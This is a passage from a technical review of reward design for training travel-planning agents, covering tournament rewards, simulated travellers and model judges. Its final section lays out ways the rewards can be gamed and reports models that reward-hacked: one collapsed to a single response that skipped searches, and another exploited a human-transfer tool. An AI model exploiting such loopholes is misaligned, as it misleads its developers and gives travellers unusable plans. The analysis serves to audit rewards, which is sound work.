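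The follow-up *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) helps separate the two changes because it includes Pref-GRPO, a method that compares every pair of plans but uses only the answers. The three systems below all had supervised fine-tuning first and used groups of 16.

| Reward | What the judge read in training | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (GRPO) | Answers | 16.4% |
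| Every pair compared (Pref-GRPO) | Answers | 32.2% |
| Seeded tournament (ArenaRL) | Tool calls and answers | 41.8% |

On these figures, comparing itineraries instead of scoring them alone accounts for about 16 of the 25 points. The rest comes from judging the tool calls, the tournament format or chance.

Scoring each output alone may also work better than GRPO's result suggests. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports, using the same judge for every reward. After one pass through the training data, comparing every pair of reports gave a score of 46.3, against 42.8 for the best method that scored each report alone. After the second pass, one of those methods, GDPO, which normalises each criterion separately, had caught up, scoring 50.7 against 50.6 for pairwise comparison. GRPO with one overall score per report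 had fallen back to 32.1, the level of the untrained model. Some of the trouble with scoring reports alone may therefore come from combining several criteria into one number.

Yang and colleagues' best tournament scored 55.1, higher than either. But they tried ten tournament settings and tested each only once, and the scores after the second pass ranged from 46.0 to 55.1. Repeating the tournament more times did not reliably help. A builder who picks one setting in advance should expect a smaller gain than the best result implies.

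### Who judged, and what people thought

Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model, judged the tournaments during training. It and Claude Sonnet 4 were also the two test judges, and the published win rates are averages across both. An average of 41.8% could mean that the win rate was about the same under each judge, or that it was about 55% under one and 29% under the other. Separate win rates for each judge would show whether the agent had mainly learned to produce itineraries that Qwen3-Max ranks highly.

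Zhang and colleagues also compared the model judges' verdicts with human ones on Open-Travel and a similar set of research tasks. They found 73.9% agreement and concluded that the gains don't simply reflect overfitting to the training judge. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with DeepTravel's judge, agreement can be high when most verdicts go one way. All eight systems in the paper's main comparison lost most of their Open-Travel matches. A better test would be to show people itineraries from before and after training and ask which they prefer.

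The team then tested the method on business data from Amap. For place searches with a clear right answer, they report a "75% to 83% gain in search accuracy", which probably means accuracy rose from 75% to 83%. The open-ended requests included one for a quiet bar near the Bund in Shanghai with a river-view terrace, open after ten. On these, what they call the core business metric rose from 69% to 80%. They don't define this metric or give the number of requests. Neither result shows whether travellers followed the plans.

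### ArenaFlow: credit for the steps that mattered

Like ordinary GRPO, ArenaRL reinforces a pointless search in the winning attempt as much as the search that decided the match. ArenaFlow keeps the tournament, but after each comparison the judge also identifies the winner's pivotal steps, such as a search that resolved a budget problem, and writes down a reusable skill.

The advantage of step k in attempt i becomes:

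A(i, k) = A(i) + max(A(i), 0) × g(i, k)

A(i) is the attempt's ordinary advantage, and g runs from 0 for a step the judge never named to 1 for the attempt's most important step. Later rounds count for more because the winner beats stronger opponents in them. Suppose the judge names the winner's fourth step in the first round and the final, and its sixth step in the semi-final. With moderate weighting by round, g is 1 for the fourth step and 0.47 for the sixth. Those steps' advantages rise to 3.05 and 2.25, while the winner's other steps keep the ordinary 1.53.

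The extra credit applies only to attempts with a positive advantage, so sensible steps in the bottom half of the group still get the full penalty. The judge can also pick the wrong steps to be given extra weight in training. Three human annotators reviewed 200 comparisons and rejected about 18% of the steps it had labelled pivotal.

The skills, by contrast, change what the agent reads. A language model merges the skills from the champion's matches into one entry and stores it. For each new request, the system retrieves three entries and adds them to the agent's instructions. One stored entry covers self-drive sightseeing trips. It includes looking up each attraction by its official name, checking whether the ticket covers the cable car, and never claiming a trip is within budget when its total is over. A skill gains value when the judge finds that a winner's pivotal steps used it. If a skill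 has a poor record after five trials, the system stops retrieving it.

ArenaFlow scored 55.4% on Open-Travel, against 35.9% for ArenaRL. This ArenaRL score differs from the other two because Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained both systems without supervised fine-tuning. Skipping that step raised ArenaRL's score on multi-day trips from 21.0% to 38.4% but lowered it on one-day trips from 58.0% to 42.6%. ArenaFlow's lead falls from 19.5 points to 13.6 when it is compared with the best published ArenaRL result.

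Most of the gain depends on the skills. Without the skill memory, ArenaFlow's score fell to 41.2%, only about five points above ArenaRL, so a builder who adopts only the new reward should expect that smaller improvement. Without step credit, the score was 48.6%. Retrieving six skills instead of three cut the score to 43.6%. The benchmark's published instructions include a space for retrieved skills, so the agent apparently receives them during the test as well.

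ArenaFlow's score rose slightly, to 56.8%, when GPT-5, which was not a test judge, replaced Qwen3-Max as the training judge. The gains therefore don't depend on using the same model for training and testing, although different model judges may still share biases that travellers don't have.

ArenaFlow needs only slightly more judge calls than ArenaRL. For eight requests with 16 attempts each, Zhang, Ding and colleagues count 128 calls for separate scores, 240 for ArenaRL, 248 for ArenaFlow and 960 for comparing every pair. The ArenaRL figure is based on one call per comparison, so scoring each pair in both orders would double it if each order needs its own call.

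### When every plan in the group is unusable

Because a ranking always has a winner, ArenaRL gives the best of eight plans an advantage of 1.53 even if all eight include an invented hotel. Training then makes that plan more likely, including the part that names the hotel. TripScore would give all eight plans −3, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

An example itinerary from Zhang and colleagues shows the milder form of this problem. Two people want a weekend of hiking on Qingcheng Back Mountain, near Chengdu, for at most 600 yuan each. The agent trained only by imitation sends them home on Saturday evening and back to the mountain on Sunday morning. ArenaRL's agent keeps them there overnight, so its plan clearly deserves to win the comparison. But the plan still needs correcting. It repeats three of Saturday's main stops on Sunday, never schedules the journey home, and gives a cost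 of 460 to 610 yuan each, which could exceed the budget.

A feasibility gate is the obvious fix, but its effect depends on where it enters the calculation. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) sorts correct answers to maths problems above incorrect ones before turning ranks into rewards. Without this sorting, average accuracy on six tests fell from 47.1% to 45.7%. In travel planning, the same sorting would stop a plan with a closed museum from beating a workable one. The sorting changes nothing when all eight plans are infeasible, because one of them still comes first. Niu and colleagues therefore also cap an incorrect answer's advantage at 0.001.

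Another approach adds a small bonus for rank to a pass-or-fail reward. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, trained coding agents with a reward of 1 for a program that passes its tests and 0 for one that fails, then adjusted the failures by up to 0.15 according to their rank, so every pass still scores higher than every failure. But if all eight attempts fail, GRPO divides by the small standard deviation of their rewards, which scales the bonuses back up to full size. Leave-one-out normalisation avoids this because it subtracts the average reward of the other attempts without dividing.

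The table applies these designs to eight infeasible plans, with evenly spaced bonuses in the third and fourth rows.

| Treatment of infeasible plans | Advantage of the best one |
|---|---|
| Rank alone | 1.53 |
| Sort below feasible plans, then rank | 1.53 |
| Bonus of up to 0.15 for rank, with GRPO | 1.53 |
| Bonus of up to 0.15 for rank, with leave-one-out | 0.17 |
| Rank, with a cap of 0.001 | 0.001 |
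| Same reward for every infeasible plan | 0 |

Setting the advantage to zero isn't always best, because one failure can be closer to success than another. Ranking the failures raised the coding agents' accuracy from 31.0% to 33.2%, while random bonuses of the same size did not help. In a separate run on Open-Travel's place searches, ArenaRL started without fine-tuning and its score rose from 0 to a peak of 71%, so it must have learned from groups of poor attempts. However, the coding judge could consult a correct solution, which a travel judge doesn't have.

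A reasonable compromise is to rank infeasible plans while the policy rarely produces feasible ones, then stop giving them positive advantages once most groups contain a feasible plan. By then, a group without one probably has a hard request or a fault common to all its plans, and rewarding the most attractive of those plans would reinforce the fault. None of these designs can teach the policy to avoid a fault unless at least one attempt is free of it.

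A gate also sets a minimum only for what it checks. If all eight plans are feasible but exhausting, the least exhausting one still gets an advantage of 1.53. GRPO with separate scores would reinforce that plan too, but the scores would be low, and a developer watching them would notice. Under ArenaRL, the average reward in every group is 0.5, however good or bad the plans are. Yang and colleagues point out that a tournament's training rewards can't show whether the model has stopped improving, so they rely on separate tests. The greedy plan used for seeding can't serve as a fixed reference because it changes with the policy. A builder can instead keep a fixed set of reference itineraries, compare the policy's new plans with them at intervals, and stop training when the win rate stops rising.

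## Rewards from simulated travellers and multi-turn conversations

The judges in DeepTravel and ArenaRL evaluate an itinerary as a finished document. Travellers go through it in order, so a slow lunch can make them miss the museum, and a tiring morning can spoil an afternoon that looks sensible in the plan. They also change their minds while planning. Some researchers therefore use a language model to simulate the traveller. The model either goes through the plan event by event and rates the trip, or talks to the agent over many turns while code scores the plans.

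### Taking the trip in simulation

*Plan Your Travel and Travel with Your Plan* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulation called Travel-Sim, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a traveller with a written profile. The simulation tracks the time, the current event, and the traveller's location, stamina and spending. After each event, the model chooses whether to move on, rest, eat or sightsee. A map service supplies routes, fares and nearby restaurants, and a separate agent uses travel blog posts to work out how each visit might go.

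Stamina follows fixed rules. An elderly couple starts with 6.5 points, loses 1.5 for each hour of sightseeing, and regains 0.5 from a meal or an hour's rest. In one example, the couple loses 2 points on the train to Beijing, then takes a taxi to the hotel, rests and has lunch. They spend the afternoon around the Shichahai lakes, ending with an hour in a rowing boat, and have 0.87 points left. Anything below 2 counts as "very tired", and they skip the hot-pot dinner in the plan.

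A check on opening hours and travel times would not have predicted that the couple would skip dinner. But the stamina rules don't force them to skip it, because a taxi uses no stamina and a meal restores some. The decision reflects how Gemini simulates a tired couple, and a real couple might have gone to dinner.

Travel-Sim turns the trip into two scores. The feasibility score compares the planned day with the simulated one. Each matching event earns up to half a point for place and half a point for time, and the time points fall to zero when the planned and simulated times are two hours apart. The couple's first day has six planned events and five simulated ones, which earn 4.34 points. Dividing by five, then multiplying by 5/6 for the missing dinner, gives 72%.

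For the personalisation score, the model rates the experience, the interest of the sights, the arrangements, the physical effort and the cost from 1 to 5. It does this after each attraction, at the end of each day and at the end of the trip:

score = 0.6 × trip + 0.4 × average over days of (0.6 × day + 0.4 × attractions)

The closing rating, which covers the whole trip, affects the score far more than the rating for any single day. Suppose every rating on a three-day trip is 4, which gives a score of 80 if a 5 counts as 100. If an exhausting second day lowers that day's rating to 2, the score falls to 76.8. If it also lowers the closing rating to 3, the score falls to 64.8.

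### A reward model that predicts the simulation

Each simulation uses about 20,000 tokens, and running all 112 trips in the benchmark costs about $12. Yang and colleagues used 20,000 requests for reinforcement learning. At the same price per trip, simulating eight attempts at each request would cost about $17,000 per pass, and training would have to wait for every trip to finish.

They therefore trained a smaller model to predict the simulated traveller's opinion. Gemini 2.0 Pro and Qwen2.5-32B each wrote plans for 1,000 synthetic requests, and the simulation assessed the resulting plans, roughly 2,000 in all. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to generate the traveller's closing assessment and score from a plan. They used this reward model first to select examples for imitation, and then to provide the main reward in 200 steps of GRPO, alongside a reward for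 correct format.

In the planning system, a strategist model lists the aspects of the trip to consider, such as route and pace, and a planning model works through them before writing the itinerary. The paper calls this approach wide-horizon thinking. With a 7B model in each role, the system scored 81.4 for personalisation and 60.7 for feasibility.

A single 7B model trained only to imitate plans by Gemini 2.5 Pro, without reinforcement learning, did better, scoring 84.2 and 73.7. The reward model had selected those plans too, so it may be useful as a filter. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also plays the traveller in the test and may favour plans like its own. The experiments don't compare the simulated reward with one from rules or an ordinary judge, so we can't tell whether simulating the trip makes a better reward.

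### From the real traveller to the learned score

Errors can enter at each step between a real traveller and the trained agent:

| Step | Possible sources of error |
|---|---|
| A model plays the traveller | Invented stamina rules, no bad weather or delays, and Gemini's idea of how such people behave |
| A reward model predicts the simulated opinion | Only about 2,000 training plans, all by two other models, and only the closing assessment as a target |
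| GRPO optimises the prediction | New kinds of plan that the reward model has never seen |

The reward model may also lack the traveller's profile, since Yang and colleagues describe its input as the travel plan and don't mention a profile. Without the profile, the model couldn't score a packed day higher for a student who would enjoy it than for a retired couple who would find it exhausting, although the simulation was meant to capture such differences.

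Moderate errors at two steps can combine into a large one. Suppose simulated ratings correlate at 0.7 with real travellers' ratings, and the learned score correlates at 0.8 with the simulated ratings. If the errors at the two steps are unrelated, the learned score's correlation with real ratings is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. With normally distributed scores, the simulated ratings would rank two plans in the same order as real travellers' ratings 75% of the time, and the learned score would do so 69% of the time. Yang and colleagues do not report the correlation at either step.

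Yang and colleagues did have three people check each simulated rating against the map and blog posts, and keep or change it. Their changes lowered the overall score from 81.4 to 75.0. The paper reports this as 92.1% agreement, but 75.0 divided by 81.4 is also 92.1%, so the figure seems to be the ratio of the two averages, not the share of ratings the reviewers accepted.

The reviewers also corrected some ratings more than others, lowering the cost rating by 13.1 points and the rating for physical effort by only 2.2. The simulated travellers bought too many expensive souvenirs and sometimes added up their spending wrongly. A reward model trained on these ratings may be too lenient about overspending.

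### Conversations that change the plan

*TRIP-Bench* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated traveller for the conversation and code for the scoring. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the traveller's messages from a list of requirements that the benchmark updates at each turn, so the code can always check the plan against the current requirements. The traveller may add a requirement, withdraw one, point out a mistake, or ask the agent to merge two plans. The longest conversations have 15 user turns and can involve more than 150 tool calls.

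The basic reward for each turn combines a feasibility gate with partial credit:

reward = F × (requirements met / requirements that apply)

F is 1 if the plan passes the basic feasibility checks and 0 otherwise. These rewards are hard to use in long conversations because much of each plan's quality carries over from the previous plan. Suppose one attempt meets 90% of requirements at the first turn and another meets 50%. The traveller then asks for a cheaper hotel, and the revised plans meet 80% and 70% respectively. Comparing the second-turn rewards directly would reinforce the first attempt, even though its revision made the plan worse and the second attempt's revision made its plan better.

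### How GTPO assigns credit between turns

Shen and colleagues' training method, Group Relative Turn-level Policy Optimization (GTPO), has three steps:

1. **Normalise each requirement within an attempt.** Subtract the attempt's average success on that requirement over all the turns where it applies, and divide by the standard deviation. The average of these values, multiplied by F, is the turn's reward, rₜ.
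2. **Take the difference between turns.** After the first turn, use dₜ = rₜ − rₜ₋₁, so that an attempt earns credit for improving its plan.
3. **Normalise across the group.** Compare dₜ with the values from other attempts at the same turn to get the advantage, which applies only to what the model wrote in that turn.

In the hotel example, leaving out the first step, the differences are −0.1 and 0.2. With only these two attempts in the group, the advantages are −1 and 1, and training reinforces the attempt that improved. If the previous plan was infeasible, GTPO instead subtracts the best reward that any attempt in the group got on that turn, so an attempt can't earn extra credit by breaking its plan and then repairing it.

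The first step makes lapses stand out. If an attempt includes a hotel with free cancellation in three turns out of four, the successful turns each score 0.58 for that requirement and the failed one scores −1.73. But the published formula gives a score of 0 in every turn both to an attempt that always meets the requirement and to one that never does.

This step also weakens the feasibility gate. An infeasible plan still earns 0, but a feasible plan can now earn less than 0 if it drops a requirement that the attempt usually meets. A plan with an invented hotel could then outscore a usable plan with a minor lapse. Anyone adopting GTPO could avoid both problems by leaving out the step, and the results suggest that this would reduce performance only slightly.

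### What GTPO gained

The table gives the percentage of conversations that each Qwen2.5 model completed successfully. The strict standard requires the final plan to pass every check. The loose standard requires basic feasibility but allows two planning faults and one unmet requirement.

| Model and training | Easy, loose | Easy, strict | Medium, loose | Medium, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, SFT only | 16 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
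| 14B, GRPO with a reward for the last turn only | 30 | 4 | 16 | 0 |
| 14B, GTPO with step 3 only | 32 | 12 | 16 | 0 |
| 14B, GTPO with steps 1 and 3 | 34 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 14B, full GTPO | 35 | 13 | 18 | 0 |
| 32B, SFT only | 32 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 32B, full GTPO | 49 | 21 | 40 | 5 |

The benchmark's overall averages imply 100 test conversations at each of these two levels, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. For the 14B model, the clearest gain over GRPO was on the strict standard for easy conversations, and most of it came from rewarding every turn. Normalising each requirement and taking differences changed the results by no more than four points.

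The 32B model's gains over supervised fine-tuning are much too large to be sampling error. However, Shen and colleagues did not train a 32B model with ordinary GRPO, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on GTPO. On the loose standard, the trained model beat Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning (42% and 16%) but not GPT-5.2 with reasoning (66% and 55%).

Shen and colleagues tested their trained models only on easy and medium conversations, because the hard ones often exceeded the models' context limit of 128,000 tokens. GTPO is therefore untested on the benchmark's hardest tasks, to which the figures of 15 user turns and 150 tool calls apply.

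The simulated traveller also needs to resemble a real one. Annotators found that its messages conveyed the intended instruction in 98% of 104 turns, which shows that it follows its script but doesn't show that people talk this way. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real users on another benchmark. The simulators inflated agents' success rates and gave uniformly positive feedback. Rule-based rewards were unrelated to the quality people perceived. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and more likely to ask questions. An agent trained with such users may get little practice with terse or irritated travellers.

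### Comfort scores from four judges

Builders who want to use a simulated traveller's opinion as the reward need evidence that the opinion is valid. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the more detailed checks. In this benchmark, four language models from different families go through each activity in an itinerary and give scores from 1 to 5 for physical comfort, environmental comfort, schedule comfort, budget comfort and satisfaction of preferences. The result is the median of their scores.

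The judges ranked the 18 agents in the study fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.65 between pairs of judges. But these rankings use each agent's average over many trips. For GRPO, the judges would have to rank several plans for the same request, which is harder because the plans are more alike.

The agents' averages were also very close, ranging from 2.90 to 3.07 on the five-point scale. One agent with a feasibility score of 0.43 out of 1 had a slightly higher comfort score than another with 0.88. A reward that included comfort scores would therefore need a separate feasibility gate.

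People then reviewed the judges' scores for 50 itineraries with 1,825 activities. They checked whether each score and its written rationale were consistent with the itinerary, the traveller's profile and the scoring rubric, and found that 93.0% were. In one error, a judge treated an activity at 09:02 as an early start and gave it a 2 for schedule comfort.

### How far the judge differs from people

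*GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) places the agent in a group chat with up to six simulated travellers. Each traveller has a hidden table of preferences, which the agent must discover by asking. Code then scores the final plan against the tables. The plan gains 2 points for each strong preference it satisfies and loses 2 for each one it violates, while weaker preferences count for 1.

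The benchmark reports the travellers' average score and a fairness measure, which is the lowest score divided by the highest. Two travellers who score 7 each have the same average as two who score 10 and 4, but fairness is 100% for the first pair and 40% for the second. This design lets code calculate a simulated traveller's satisfaction, although a language model generated the travellers' preferences, using real user profiles as a guide.

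A model judge separately rates the quality of each conversation, including how well the agent used its tools and handled disagreements. To validate the judge, three people rated 100 conversations on the same five-point scale. The judge's ratings differed from theirs by 0.77 points on average, compared with a reported 0.62 between humans. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the judge adds only a little disagreement.

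The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 0.62 is the annotators' average distance from the median of their three ratings. If three people rate a conversation 2, 3 and 5, they are on average 1 point from the median (distances of 1, 0 and 2) and 2 points from one another (distances of 1, 2 and 3). With three people, the second average is always twice the first, so the annotators differed from one another by about 1.24 points on average. By this measure, the judge was closer to the annotators than they were to each other.

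However, as with the agreement rate for DeepTravel's judge, a judge could do well on this measure by giving nearly every conversation the same rating. A difference of 1.24 points between people on a five-point scale also suggests they had quite different ideas of quality.

As a second check, Cheng and colleagues had a model review the judge's reasoning. The reviewer gave top marks to 98.4% of verdicts, but it was the same model as the judge, so it may share the judge's mistakes. The judge also gave GPT-5.1's conversations an average of 85.2 out of 100, although only 1% of that agent's plans passed every validity check. The judge's instructions leave such faults to the code, so its score is unsafe as a reward on its own.

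### Why a consistent rationale is weaker evidence than a matching rating

Suppose a model simulating a couple in their sixties gives a day with a long hill walk a 2 for physical comfort because of their ages. A reviewer can confirm that the plan includes the walk, the profile gives their ages, and the rubric tells the model to consider both. The rationale is consistent, but the real couple may walk in the hills every weekend and rate the day a 5. The reviewer can't detect the error because they rely on the same profile and rubric as the model.

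More than one score can also pass a consistency check. A reviewer who agrees with a 2 for the hill walk might also have agreed with a 3 and a slightly milder rationale. If a rival plan scores 2.5, the choice between 2 and 3 determines which of the two plans GRPO reinforces. Reviewers are also more likely to accept the model's score if they see it before forming their own opinion.

The 93.0% for Trip+ is therefore no better evidence than TripScore's 60% agreement with travel experts, who chose between plans without seeing a score. Chen and colleagues write that their simulations "should never substitute for actual human feedback". In a stronger test, the person who made a request would rate several plans without seeing the simulator's scores, and researchers would then compare the two rankings. None of these four projects reports such a test.

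## Where an itinerary reward can be gamed

A builder can find many of a reward's loopholes before training by reading its formula and looking for changes to a plan that raise the score without helping the traveller. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from self-driving cars. The published score compares a planned path with paths that people have rated, but only at three and five seconds, so the planned path could swerve in between without lowering the score. The score also counts only the best match among up to three rated paths, so a model could learn to aim for whichever is easiest to match. For training, the researchers compared positions at every second up to five and replaced the best match with a weighted average whose weights depend only on the human ratings. They still reported their results with the original score.

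There is little direct evidence of gaming in travel planning. One team observed a model exploiting TravelPlanner's scoring, and DeepTravel's developers list warning signs from training. The TripScore loopholes described below follow from its published formulas and prompts. Qu and colleagues don't report that their trained models used any of them, and some depend on code details that their paper doesn't specify.

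### A model that gave every traveller the same answer

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of gaming in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, when they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with TravelPlanner's original scoring. The learning curves showed steady improvement, but when the researchers read the trajectories, they found that all of them had collapsed into the same response.

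One request was for a seven-day trip from Punta Gorda, Florida, to three cities in Wisconsin for $5,700. The model mentioned flights, hotels, restaurants and driving distances in its reasoning text but searched for none of them. It only called the benchmark's planning tool with a short restatement of the request. In this set-up, calling that tool ends the attempt, and the model had learned that certain wordings reliably earned a high reward.

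Penaloza and colleagues found that nearly all of the score came from a few basic constraints. They don't say how the response met them, but it may have passed checks that succeed when there is nothing to examine. An empty itinerary can't repeat a restaurant or an attraction, mix conflicting modes of transport, break a minimum stay, put an activity in the wrong city or include an invented place. If the code counts each of these as a pass, an empty plan meets six of TravelPlanner's eight commonsense constraints and earns 0.75 for common sense.

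*HyperMCTS* (2026), a method that searches over an agent's possible actions, guards against this in its travel score. A commonsense category earns credit only if the code ran at least one check in it and every check passed. A builder who copies this rule needs to exempt categories that don't apply, since a day trip, for example, has no hotel to check.

Penaloza and colleagues chose a different fix, which was to pair easier constraints with harder ones. Once the plan includes a valid restaurant, for example, the code checks whether it suits the traveller's diet. The original scoring gives no credit for harder constraints until the plan meets all the easier ones, so a weak model that never gets that far can only collect points for the easier ones. A gate like this can therefore encourage gaming if the model earns partial credit before the gate and rarely passes it. TripScore avoids this particular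 problem because a plan scores 0 whether it fails one commonsense check or five.

The same team also trained agents on a customer-service benchmark. They removed a tool for transferring the customer to a human because it consistently led to reward hacking. In both cases, the model exploited an action that ended the attempt early, so an auditor should check what reward an agent gets by taking each such action immediately.

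### Shares that rise when the plan gets smaller

TripScore measures how well a plan matches the traveller's interests by the share of its attractions that are of a preferred type. Suppose a traveller who likes history gets a plan with five historic sights, a market, a garden and a viewpoint. The attraction score is 5/8, or 0.625. If the model deletes the last three, the score rises to 5/5, or 1, although the traveller sees no more history than before.

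The deletion raises the reward only slightly. Attractions count for a tenth of the preference score when the traveller states all four preferences, and the preference score adds at most 0.1 to the reward, so the gain is 0.375 × 0.01, or about 0.004. If attractions were the only stated preference and the code averaged over stated preferences alone, the gain would be 0.0375. The schedule-density rule also limits the loophole. If the deletions leave one day of a three-day trip with under four hours of activity, the plan loses about 0.083.

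The model could also raise the share by adding entries. TripScore's rule against repeated attractions counts only non-consecutive repeats, so listing a museum twice in a row, once for its east wing and once for its west, carries no penalty. If the code counts entries, splitting each of the five historic sites this way raises the attraction score from 5/8 to 10/13, or 0.77. The planning model's instructions forbid listing the same item twice, but none of the published scoring rules enforces this for consecutive entries.

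Rewarding the number of matching sights instead of their share of the itinerary would remove the incentive to delete other sights, but it would encourage the model to pack in more historic sites. A cap, such as full credit for two different matching sights a day, would limit both incentives.

### Distances measured against the plan itself

TripScore's clustering rule counts a hop as long if its distance is in the top fifth of the distances between the plan's own activities. A plan with ten activities has 45 pairs of activities, so the nine longest distances count as long. If two of those nine are same-day hops, the score is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

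If every distance doubles, so that hops of 4 and 6 kilometres become 8 and 12, the same nine pairs are still the longest and the score is still 0.8. The traveller spends much longer in transit, but none of TripScore's six commonsense checks measures travel time between attractions in the same city.

Moving one activity much further away can even improve the score. Suppose a four-day plan has ten activities over the first three days and a single all-day activity in town on the fourth. The 11 activities make 55 pairs, of which 11 count as far. If two of these are same-day hops, the score is 1 − 2/11, or 0.82. If the fourth day's activity is replaced with one 150 kilometres away, its distances to the other ten activities take ten of the 11 places. At most one same-day hop can then count as far, so the score rises to at least 0.91. The distant activity isn't penalised because it is the only one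 that day, assuming that the code doesn't treat the hotel as an activity. The reward rises by at least 0.02, even though the fourth day now includes 300 kilometres of travel.

The training reward in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* avoids a similar problem because it is an average whose weights the model can't affect. A builder could likewise set the threshold for a long hop in advance, for example at 30 minutes by the map service's estimate, with a different value for large cities if necessary.

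### Hotel stars, activity labels and stated hours

TripScore assesses budget by the hotel's star rating, and a "cost-effective" trip corresponds to zero to two stars. The table compares two three-night plans for a traveller who asks for a cost-effective trip.

| | Plan with a two-star hotel | Plan with a three-star hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel | $180 a night | $110 a night |
| Flights | $900 | $350 |
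| Total | $1,440 | $680 |
| Budget score | 1 | 0 |

The plan that costs more than twice as much scores 0.03 higher overall if the traveller states all four preferences and everything else is equal. The rule also lets the model spend the traveller's money to improve the schedule. If an expensive morning flight turns a three-hour first day into a five-hour one, the reward for a three-day trip rises by 0.083 whatever the fare.

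The physical-effort rule relies on activity labels such as hiking, so nine hours on foot around museums and an old town counts as a light day. A model trained to satisfy a request for light effort could learn to avoid a gentle one-hour hike and schedule the nine hours of walking instead.

Schedule density depends on the hours of activity in a day, and Qu and colleagues don't say where those hours come from. The itinerary format in their prompt has no field for visit length and places activities only in the morning, afternoon or evening. If the code reads visit lengths from the model's text, the model can change them. Four museums at three hours each make a 12-hour day, which breaks the 10-hour limit. If the model writes 2 hours 15 minutes for each, the day totals nine hours and passes, although the traveller still has the same four museums to see. On a three-day trip, this raises the reward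 by 0.083. It can also raise the pacing score if the new total is closer to the pace the traveller asked for.

If the hours come from Trip.com's database, this loophole doesn't exist. Anyone reimplementing TripScore has to choose where to get the hours, and a source the model can't edit is safer.

### What the weights make worthwhile

For minimal requests, all the traveller's stated preferences together are worth at most 0.10. Schedule density is worth 0.25, so one day outside the range of 4 to 10 hours on a three-day trip costs a third of that, about 0.083. Suppose three feasible plans are perfect except for the faults below:

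| Three-day plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows every preference, one badly paced day | 3.017 |
| Ignores every preference, no badly paced days | 3.000 |
| Follows every preference, two badly paced days | 2.933 |

A plan that ignores the traveller's budget, pace, interests and fitness can therefore outscore one that respects them all but has two 10.5-hour days. The trade-off also changes with the length of the trip. On a five-day trip, each badly paced day lowers the score by 0.05, so two of them lower it exactly as much as ignoring every preference.

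Qu and colleagues trained with only the five rule-based measures, which could make the imbalance slightly worse. If their training code divides by the weights of those five measures instead of all seven, one badly paced day in three lowers the reward by 0.093.

If the weight on preferences is low only because the experts compared plans that followed preferences about equally well, it could describe the experts' choices accurately and still be wrong for training. During training, a policy can drift towards plans that ignore preferences altogether. A builder can guard against this by giving a plan no credit for quality unless it reaches a minimum preference score.

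### What the judges take on trust

For free-form requests, a model judge rates how well the itinerary fulfils the request. If the plan gives IDs for its transport, attractions and hotels, the judge "may assume these details are authentic and reliable". This is reasonable because the judge doesn't see the database. A separate format check confirms that each item comes from the supplied data, and another confirms details such as names and departure times. A plan with an invented hotel therefore gets −3, however highly the judge would rate it.

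There are at least three situations in which the format checks may not protect the judge:

- **Attractions from outside the data.** The planning prompt allows these if the model leaves the ID blank, whereas TripScore's list of constraints treats any attraction from outside the data as a hallucination. If the code follows the prompt, an invented attraction with a blank ID can pass. Its opening hours would also be missing. Qu and colleagues mark missing hours as unknown, and if an unknown value passes the opening-hours check, the model can avoid that check by choosing places that the database lacks.
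- **Claims in the description.** A real hotel with the correct ID might come with an invented airport shuttle or river view. The published checks cover whether a description belongs to the right attraction, but they don't mention verifying every claim in it.
- **Reuse without the gate.** Someone who borrows the judge's prompt for another reward also borrows the assumption about IDs, and may have no check behind it.

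The planning prompt also asks for a recommendation in the itinerary, up to 50 words long, to "make user feel that this itinerary is very suitable". If the judge receives this text with the plan, its input includes an argument for a high rating written by the model being rated. Each rating point is worth 0.28, so removing the recommendation before scoring is a sensible precaution.

Under another instruction, the judge must not deduct anything when the traveller asks for several options and the model supplies only one. Training against this judge would give a model no incentive to offer alternatives.

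Qu and colleagues switched the judges off during training, so their models had no chance to learn these tricks. Builders who want to train on free-form requests would need to turn the request judge on, and their models could then learn to exploit it. Experiments in other fields have measured how much models exploit judges that use rubrics.

### Fewer tool calls, fewer ways to fail

DeepTravel's reward is 1 only if one judge passes the itinerary and another passes every tool response. Each search adds a way to fail, and none earns credit directly. At the 95% pass rate per turn used earlier, going from three searches to seven lowers the chance that every tool response passes from 86% to 70%. If the itinerary judge passes 70% of plans based on three searches, it must pass at least 86% of those based on seven for the average reward to be as high.

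Many useful searches won't achieve this, because the first judge doesn't see the tool responses. An agent that searches for a hotel and miscopies the price gets a reward of 0. If the agent names a hotel from memory without searching, the second judge has no hotel result to check the plan against and may pass it, in which case the agent gets a reward of 1.

Taken literally, the rule would also give full reward to an agent that makes no tool calls if its itinerary looks feasible, because there would be no tool responses to fail the check. A builder can prevent this by requiring every train, flight and hotel in the plan to match an item in a tool response.

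Ning and colleagues' advice on monitoring fits the same pattern, though they don't report an agent that did this. They track the average number of turns and the length of responses during training, and warn that "unusually short responses and few turns often signal reward hacking". The warning appears in a list of diagnostics, without an example, so we can't tell from it how common the problem was or what form it took.

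The rest of their list helps to separate gaming from other faults:

| What changes in training | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Unusually short responses and few turns | Reward hacking |
| Few successful tool calls and few successful responses from the judge | Errors in the sandbox or the reward system |
| Very few requests left after filtering | Requests that are too easy or too hard |
| Low entropy (little variety in the model's choices) | Too little exploration |
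| Very large gradient norms | Unstable training |

A fall in the number of turns can also be an improvement. Ning and colleagues found that the untrained model called tools too often and that imitation training reduced the calls to a more suitable number. An auditor should therefore look at which searches disappear. If the plans still include hotels but the agent has stopped searching for them, the agent is probably making them up.

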